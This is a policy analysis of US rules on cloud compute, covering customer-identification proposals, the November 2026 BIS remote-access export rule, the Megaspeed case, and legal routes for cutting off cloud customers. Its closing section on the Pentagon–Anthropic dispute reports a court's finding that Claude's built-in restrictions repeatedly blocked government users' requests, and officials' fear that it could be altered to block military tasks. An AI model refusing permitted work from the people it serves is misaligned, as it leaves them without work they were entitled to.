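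A provider would also have to report any dealing with a foreign person that it knew resulted, or "could result", in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, and the government could infer that awareness if a provider had deliberately avoided finding out. If a foreign company ordered 50,000 linked H100s for three months and mentioned a new language model to the sales staff, the provider would clearly have to report the order. If the company ordered 2,000 chips and gave no reason, the provider would have to guess whether the rule applied, and a cautious provider would report the order.

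The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a separate rule in September 2024 for developers and cluster owners. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) traces the rule to the part of Biden's order that relied on the Defense Production Act. Companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above 10^20 operations a second that they had or planned for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) notes that BIS raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. BIS could then send follow-up questions about the reports. It expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated that their reports would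 take about 5,000 hours a year in total.

Under this proposal, Amazon would have reported its cluster and Anthropic would have reported its training run. Amazon would not have routinely reported Anthropic's activity, although BIS could have asked about it. Neither 2024 proposal, therefore, would have had cloud providers routinely report on large American customers. That reporting is the part of Egan and Heim's scheme that would reveal an unknown frontier developer in the United States.

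### Objections to the proposals

Critics worried that the identity checks would drive away foreign customers. A European company with no interest in frontier AI, for example, might choose a European provider to avoid giving its ownership records to an American one. Egan and Heim warn that their own scheme carries this risk too, since privacy-conscious customers could move to places with looser rules if one country acted alone. They therefore want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to coordinate rules on money laundering. The risk was surely greater under the January 2024 proposal than under theirs, because small customers can switch providers easily, while few companies outside the United States could supply 50,000 H100s at short notice.

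The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, had a different objection to the September 2024 proposal. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) criticised its use of compute thresholds to decide which models deserved attention. If compute is a poor guide to danger, officials will receive reports on harmless models and none on some dangerous ones. Egan and Heim partly concede this, acknowledging that some models that could help with biological or chemical weapons need little compute. They would leave those models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm officials with reports.

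### What is in force in December 2026

Trump revoked Biden's EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the September 2024 proposal never became a final rule. The older EO 13984 provides separate authority for identity checks. The Commerce Department could in principle still use it, but no general duty to identify cloud customers has resulted.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in December 2026 |
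|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Providers identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | No duty in force |
| September 2024 proposal | Developers and cluster owners report on themselves | Never final; Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could require licences for using controlled chips over a network | Passed the House in January 2026 |
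| Cloud Security Act | Providers could report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| BIS remote access rule | Licences for chips in data centres that serve certain foreign companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The BIS rule is the nearest thing to a customer check in current US law. It applies when a data centre provides compute equivalent to more than about 760 H100s to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises data centre operators and cloud companies to reassess how they investigate their customers. They will have to trace a large customer's ownership at least as far as its ultimate parent. But the rule is an export control and doesn't require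 providers to report on frontier training in general. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 369 votes to 22, so there is evidently some support in Congress for going further on China.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, announced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. It would change current law so that cloud providers could voluntarily tell the government about suspected misuse, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*. They need permission because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, with exceptions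 for emergencies and a few other cases. A provider with only a vague suspicion might well decide that it was safer not to report it.

The sponsors describe the bill differently. In Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, Moolenaar says it "will require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying who their users are, which sounds like a mandatory check. If the bill contains only the reporting provision, its effect would depend on how willing providers are to report paying customers and whether they know who those customers are. Banks, by contrast, must report and are legally protected from customers who sue them for doing so.

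At least one large provider, Microsoft, wants a mandatory scheme. Its president, Brad Smith, called for KYC rules in 2023 and again in a speech on 8 December 2026, when he asked the government to make cloud providers vet customers who build AI and flag suspicious activity (The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*). *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which Microsoft published with the speech, proposes that providers identify who obtains frontier-scale compute and who ultimately controls it, then watch for signs of evasion or serious misuse. It also calls for governments to agree on common minimum checks, so that customers cannot simply move to the most lenient country. Microsoft can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than a small competitor can, which is a reason to examine the details carefully but not to dismiss the idea.

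The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Smith has also argued that customer checks would add protection where people use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests and close a user's account. The developer of a downloaded model can do neither, and the cloud provider may be the only company that knows who is running it. However, a rule meant to catch misuse of these models would have to cover rentals of a few dozen chips, so its cost could not be reliably estimated from the low cost of a scheme for a few dozen frontier customers.

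### What a provider's report would add to a developer's

European and Californian laws place the main duties on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Renting H100s to perform that many operations would cost about $19 million, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

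California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training of the same model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but they need not announce a training run in advance. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 left those checks out. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would also require the largest developers to report critical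 incidents and undergo audits.

All of these laws and drafts depend on the developer coming forward, so a cloud provider's report would be most useful when a developer doesn't. If an unknown company rented 50,000 chips for two months, the provider would have a record of it during the training. California might otherwise learn of the model only when the company released it, or never if the company kept it for internal use.

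Checking the numbers of a developer that does report is harder. Suppose a company declares a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, and its only provider estimates that the company used 2.5 × 10^26 in total. The declaration could still be honest, because Egan and Heim point out that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself, due to experiments and repeated attempts. If the provider's total were only 8 × 10^25, the developer must have made a mistake or used chips elsewhere, and a regulator could ask which.

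A regulator could learn almost nothing about a single training run from the total compute used by one of the largest developers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year, some 200 times California's threshold. To check a particular run, the regulator would need to know which cluster it ran on and when. Somebody would also have to add up reports from competing providers, since OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several.

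A provider could not report on most of what the European and Californian laws cover, such as whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities or had a serious incident. A second report also wouldn't help much at Google or Meta, because they would be reporting on themselves. The government would have to inspect the machines itself or hire someone else to do it.

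## How does US export law reach rented computing power?

American export law controls goods, software and technical information that leave the United States or pass from one foreign country to another. A rented chip stays where it is, and the customer uses it over a network. In January 2009 BIS, the agency that administers these controls, advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, until November 2026 export controls did not stop a data centre from giving customers remote access to chips that it would have needed a licence to ship to them.

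This mattered little until October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions, and from 17 November 2023 sellers also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiaries in most other countries. A Chinese developer could therefore not freely buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company and copy the trained model back to China.

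### Partial measures, 2025–2026

In its last week, the Biden administration addressed rentals in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with few limits for close allies and caps for most other countries. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that recipients had to certify that they would not pass computing power on to other destinations, including through infrastructure-as-a-service rentals. Industry and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

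The new administration then loosened the controls on sales. On 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. BIS put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it reviews licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy covers chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules, and below 6,500 gigabytes a second in memory bandwidth. The H200 is within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast.

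The January rule also set conditions on remote use. The Chinese buyer must have customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access, and the licence application must list remote users located or headquartered in certain named countries. BIS applied these conditions only to chips going to China, so a Malaysian company that rented chips to Chinese customers did not have to meet them.

On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries still applied. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed that requirement, so some companies thought it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS said it remained in force because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using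 the chips they had until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that it had neither defined that phrase nor given a timetable. The guidance confirmed that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to obtain chips, but it did not stop the company from renting computing power.

Congress was working on a more direct answer, the Remote Access Security Act. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, arguing that physical export controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not by early December, when *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), still listed it among forthcoming legislation.

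### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in South-East Asian data centres. US officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the US government's account of its investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who had led it. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore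 to Malaysia.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and the board brought him back less than two weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

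On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that officials are likely to refuse licence applications to supply them. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has said it did "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

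Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers had apparently been lawful, and a rule on remote access changes that. It does not change the law on smuggling chips into China, which was already illegal. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, nearly four fifths of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If that estimate is roughly right, a rule on rentals leaves much of China's access to restricted chips unaddressed.

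### How the November rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it, which they can do until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

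The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, which applies to the movement of chips and does not redefine renting as an export. It requires a licence to export or hand over advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The supplier still needs a licence if these companies get access indirectly, such as through a reseller.

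The rule can apply to a Japanese company that buys chips made in Taiwan because US export law also covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Many export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster notes that this rule has no such exemption, so it still applies when the chips are put into a foreign-made server.

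"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the January 2024 proposal on cloud customers, so not asking does not protect a supplier. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the embargoed countries.

Suppose a Japanese data centre company orders 2,000 H100s and has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore. A supplier who knows this needs a licence before delivering the chips. If the Japanese company instead had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips, and the developer approached it a year later, the supplier did nothing wrong. But the data centre's owner or operator, even one that took no part in the original sale, would need a licence before starting the service, because the new rental changes the use of the chips.

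The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12,000,000 TPP, which an operator adds up across linked data centres. Sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. An operator with 500 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two linked sites would be over the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest, and that they comment on how the total should be calculated. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", while the law firm describes a total for "companies", so it is unclear whether an operator must count together two unrelated Chinese customers who each rent 500 H100s at the same data centre. A careful operator would do so until BIS clarifies the rule.

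BIS excludes commercial recommender systems, the models that online shops and social media companies use to choose products and posts. It reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But recommender systems are trained and run on the same chips as language models. A data centre that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese social media company would need to know which kind of model the company was training. The monitoring methods tested so far mostly distinguish training from other work, so the data centre might have to rely largely on the customer's word.

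### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but each counts half as much, so the TPP is the same.

At 40 per cent utilisation, the largest cluster of H100s that stays within the threshold would need this long for a training run of 10^26 operations:

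- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- 760 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten years

Training in 8-bit formats might halve the time. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, would have taken about four years to train on such a cluster. Meta used 16,384 chips for much of the training run. With Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, the threshold is roughly 300 chips.

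The government could have set the threshold 20 times higher if it had wanted to stop only frontier training runs. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on clusters of about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times as many as the new rule allows without a licence. Even the Diffusion Rule had a larger exception for small orders. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), puts the limit at 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, though Chinese companies could not use the exception.

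The low threshold makes more sense as a limit on Chinese companies' computing power in general. BIS refers to training advanced models in its summary, but to both training and running them in its fuller explanation. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Even at 10 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s could produce about 8 billion tokens a day from the largest Llama 3 model, enough for a substantial chatbot business. Renting them would cost about $18 million a year at October 2026 prices. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from several small rentals.

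The rule differs from the reporting schemes meant to make frontier AI safer because it depends on the customer's nationality. The content of the model matters only for the recommender exclusion. An American company would not need a licence under § 744.24 to rent a million chips for a dangerous experiment, while a Chinese university spin-off would need one to rent 800 chips to study protein folding. BIS's stated reasons for the rule do include dangers from AI, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but only from AI in the hands of these countries.

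Under the rule, BIS reviews applications for such rentals case by case, as it now does for sales of H200s to China. A future administration could approve most applications or almost none without changing the rule.

### Existing customers and past rentals

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot remove chips from a building in Malaysia, but it can try to stop the owner from getting new ones. This is a serious threat to an operator that wants to keep up with its competitors, but much less of one if the operator plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

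The government and industry lawyers disagree about whether such rentals were lawful before the rule. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about past deployments as significant but contestable. BIS presents § 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", which already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. If a Malaysian operator bought chips to rent to a Chinese developer, one could argue that the chips were "for" the developer, and that the seller or the operator had broken the law.

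The argument seems weak. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and Wiley Rein states that export controls did not bar these services before November 2026. If the older requirement had already covered them, the new section would have served little purpose. Still, the uncertainty may make a company's lenders and suppliers nervous, even if BIS never brings a case.

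### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires licences for all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The government also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter export controls.

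Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need these country licences, provided the supplier reports the transaction. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian competitor could not. A security argument for this exclusion is that American officials can more easily investigate and punish an American company. But the exclusion also gives the hyperscalers a commercial advantage in some fast-growing markets and makes these countries more dependent on them. American companies are still subject to § 744.24, so the remote access control would apply if Amazon rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer.

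Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. For an honest operator in one of the five countries, this means applying for each purchase and facing checks on its customers. Suppliers had a short grace period, until 21 December, to complete shipments already on the way.

### The cost to industry

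SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues work, tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). For comparison, OpenAI's whole cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion. The SemiAnalysis total probably overstates the lasting loss, because some delayed contracts may go ahead once operators have licences or find other customers. It is also a poor measure of whether the rule is working, because it would count a cancelled project for local hospitals along with the cancelled rentals to Chinese developers that the government wanted.

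SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may train models in China and run them abroad. This would make sense because a training cluster easily exceeds the threshold, while a finished model can run on many small groups of chips. If a developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, each would supply less than 12,000,000 TPP. The provision on linked data centres would make this harder if the sites shared their workload, but an operator might not know that its customer had nine other suppliers.

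Supporters of the rule consider these burdens acceptable. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step that would help protect America's lead in AI. He and Lawler have a good argument about consistency, since it is hard to see why a Chinese developer considered too dangerous to own 10,000 Blackwell chips in Shanghai should be free to use them in Malaysia. The case for the low threshold is less clear, because BIS will have to review applications from many small customers one at a time.

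### Data centres inside the United States

BIS's descriptions of the rule leave some doubt about whether it covers data centres in the United States. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its explanation of § 744.24 uses the phrase "wherever located". Read alone, the second wording might seem to cover a Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s in Virginia.

Section 744.24 is better read as not covering computing power rented from data centres in the United States. It requires a licence for exports, for reexports from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a foreign country. If Nvidia delivers chips to a data centre in Virginia and they stay there, none of these takes place. BIS also refers to foreign or overseas data centres when it explains the rule's purpose and the duty to get a licence after a change of use. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's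 old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Oddly, a Chinese developer may therefore find it legally easier to rent a large cluster in the United States than in Malaysia.

This gap may be less dangerous than it looks, because American courts and investigators can reach a provider in Virginia directly, and the provider can end the service at once. The Commerce Department could also use President Trump's 2021 order to restrict the customer's account. But the provider has no general duty to find out who its customer is, and § 744.24 gives it no reason to check. The Remote Access Security Act could give domestic controls a firmer basis, because it would let BIS regulate the use of a chip over a network even if no one had exported it.

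## What happens when a provider is told to cut off a customer?

A cloud provider can stop a customer's jobs within minutes, but a government needs legal grounds to make it do so. The Commerce Department unit that Egan and Heim wanted for this purpose does not exist, and no federal statute clearly lets an official order a provider to drop an American developer because its training run looks dangerous. Providers have cut off customers in several political disputes since 2021, mostly under their own contract terms or because of sanctions. None of these disputes involved a frontier training run, so they are only indirect evidence of how a cutoff would work in that case.

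### Stopping a training run or a deployed model

When a provider halts a training run, the developer loses the work done since the software last saved the model's state. Nobody outside the developer depends on the model yet, so the main cost is idle hardware. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s cost about $6.6 million a day. If the run turns out to be harmless, the developer can resume from the saved copy.

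The developer can also take that copy elsewhere. The parameters of the largest Llama 3 model would take about 11 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit connection. A copy from which training can resume is several times larger, but the developer could still transfer it within hours. An order to stop a run therefore has to cover stored files as well as chips. The provider could freeze the developer's files, delete them or let the developer retrieve them. Freezing makes the most sense while the developer can still challenge the decision, because a freeze can be undone, but it does not affect copies kept elsewhere.

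Cutting off a deployed model immediately affects everyone who uses it, but the developer may need only a few dozen chips to run another copy. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon all offer Anthropic's model Claude. If one of them stopped offering it, many users could switch to another. To take such a model out of use, a government would have to get every provider that runs it to stop.

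In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, which revealed how much the US government relied on one model. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, but the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Claude as deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, a military AI tool. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single model supplier, according to Fortune (2026).

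Anthropic could not have switched off the Pentagon's copies of its models itself, because only whoever operates the machines can do that. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, or see what users ask it.

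### Legal grounds in the United States

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers, allows the fastest action. The president can use it to restrict dealings with foreigners and to freeze their property. The Treasury usually adds names to its sanctions lists without warning, and American companies must then stop serving the people listed unless they have a licence. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, so a cautious provider may cut off more than the law requires. The target can sue or ask the Treasury to reconsider, but only after being listed.

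The Act does not cover purely American dealings, and it exempts the exchange of informational materials. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to use the Act to bar American companies from hosting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but two federal courts blocked the ban, partly because of this exemption. Nobody has settled how the exemption applies to AI models. Renting out chips looks more like an ordinary commercial service than an exchange of information, but publishing a model's parameters is harder to classify.

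In 2024, Congress passed a law that gave TikTok's owner 270 days to sell the app and set penalties of up to $5,000 per American user for companies that kept hosting it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump declined to enforce it, and Oracle continued to host TikTok. Even a clear law that the courts uphold may have little effect if the president chooses not to enforce it.

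The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies provide a service than to making them refuse one. It lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before others. A government could in theory displace a customer by filling a data centre with its own priority work, but this would be a strained use of the law. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions on its use. He also threatened to exclude the company as a security risk. The California court pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because they implied that Anthropic was both essential to national security and a danger to it.

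A provider can often act more simply under its own contract. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend an account that breaks its acceptable use policy, without an official finding. However, a very large customer can negotiate stronger protection, and the provider, not the government, decides whether to suspend the account. Officials can ask a provider to enforce its terms, but in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that they may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Threatening a provider would be legally risky if the developer had recently criticised the government.

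### Amazon and Microsoft, 2021–2025

| Customer | Who decided | Warning | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, a social network (2021) | Amazon | About a day, after several earlier complaints | Returned with a smaller host after five weeks |
| Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit (2025) | Microsoft | Seven weeks of publicity | Moved its data, reportedly planning to use Amazon |
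| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner (2025) | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Changed email provider and sued; Microsoft restored service in about a week |
| Karim Khan, prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (2025) | Disputed; followed US sanctions | Not public | Moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service |

Amazon suspended the account of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* recounts that Amazon had told Parler several times that users' posts broke its policy, and that Parler did not deny it. Amazon promised to preserve Parler's data so that Parler could move to another host.

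Parler sued, alleging that Amazon had acted for political reasons and to favour Twitter. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service and found the evidence for the antitrust claim "dwindlingly slight" (SiliconANGLE, *Parler stays offline after judge blocks attempt to reinstate it on Amazon*, 2021). Meanwhile, Parler had only a bare-bones page on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*, 2021). Parler complained that Amazon's refusal had made it toxic to other hosts (Public Citizen, *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*). If Parler is right, one provider's refusal can lead other providers to refuse, even without an order.

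In August 2025, the Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An internal review found preliminary evidence to support the reports, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Microsoft said that its reviewers had used the company's own business records and had not looked at the unit's data. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Its president told staff that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that the company decides what to offer its customers (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

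The cut-off probably came too late to stop the surveillance. The unit seems to have moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend more of its business with the Israeli government. Microsoft had no public standard for how much evidence would justify that, and the unit had no independent body to appeal to.

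Sanctions played a part in the other two cases. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara, which is partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft and runs a refinery with about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither American nor Indian law required this. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data. Microsoft restored the services soon after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, so the court never had to decide whether the suspension was lawful.

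In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, over the court's investigations of Israeli officials. Khan later lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it was in contact with the court before Khan was disconnected and never suspended services to the court as a whole, but accounts differ on who decided to disconnect him. The court later planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. Khan recovered quickly, but an email account is much easier to replace than 100,000 linked chips, so his case is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would fare.

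### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute began over the terms of a contract. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, he announced that he was designating it a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

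Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the military. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which gets most of its chips from Amazon and Google. An official would, in effect, have cut off a frontier developer's compute without relying on any law about compute.

The formal designations in March were much narrower, covering only the use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. By 6 March the three cloud companies had said they would keep offering Claude to other customers. Amazon also helped its defence customers switch to alternatives on its own cloud, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial activity. Anthropic kept its compute, and in May it rented an entire data centre from SpaceX, another military contractor.

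The announcement still hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. One is a defence procurement provision, section 3252, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that:

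- officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment
- Anthropic had no meaningful notice or chance to answer before the measures took effect
- section 3252 concerns sabotage by an adversary, and a supplier's open insistence on contract terms does not qualify
- Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment

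On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concerns because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges held that the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the judges also thought officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block military tasks.

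The two courts applied different statutes, so one designation could be valid without the other. But they reached opposite conclusions on speech and notice from largely the same events. The majority reasonably argues that a military buyer must be able to trust the maker of a system it cannot fully inspect, but that is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. The claim that officials feared sabotage is also hard to reconcile with a 4 March email in which the Pentagon's negotiator told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

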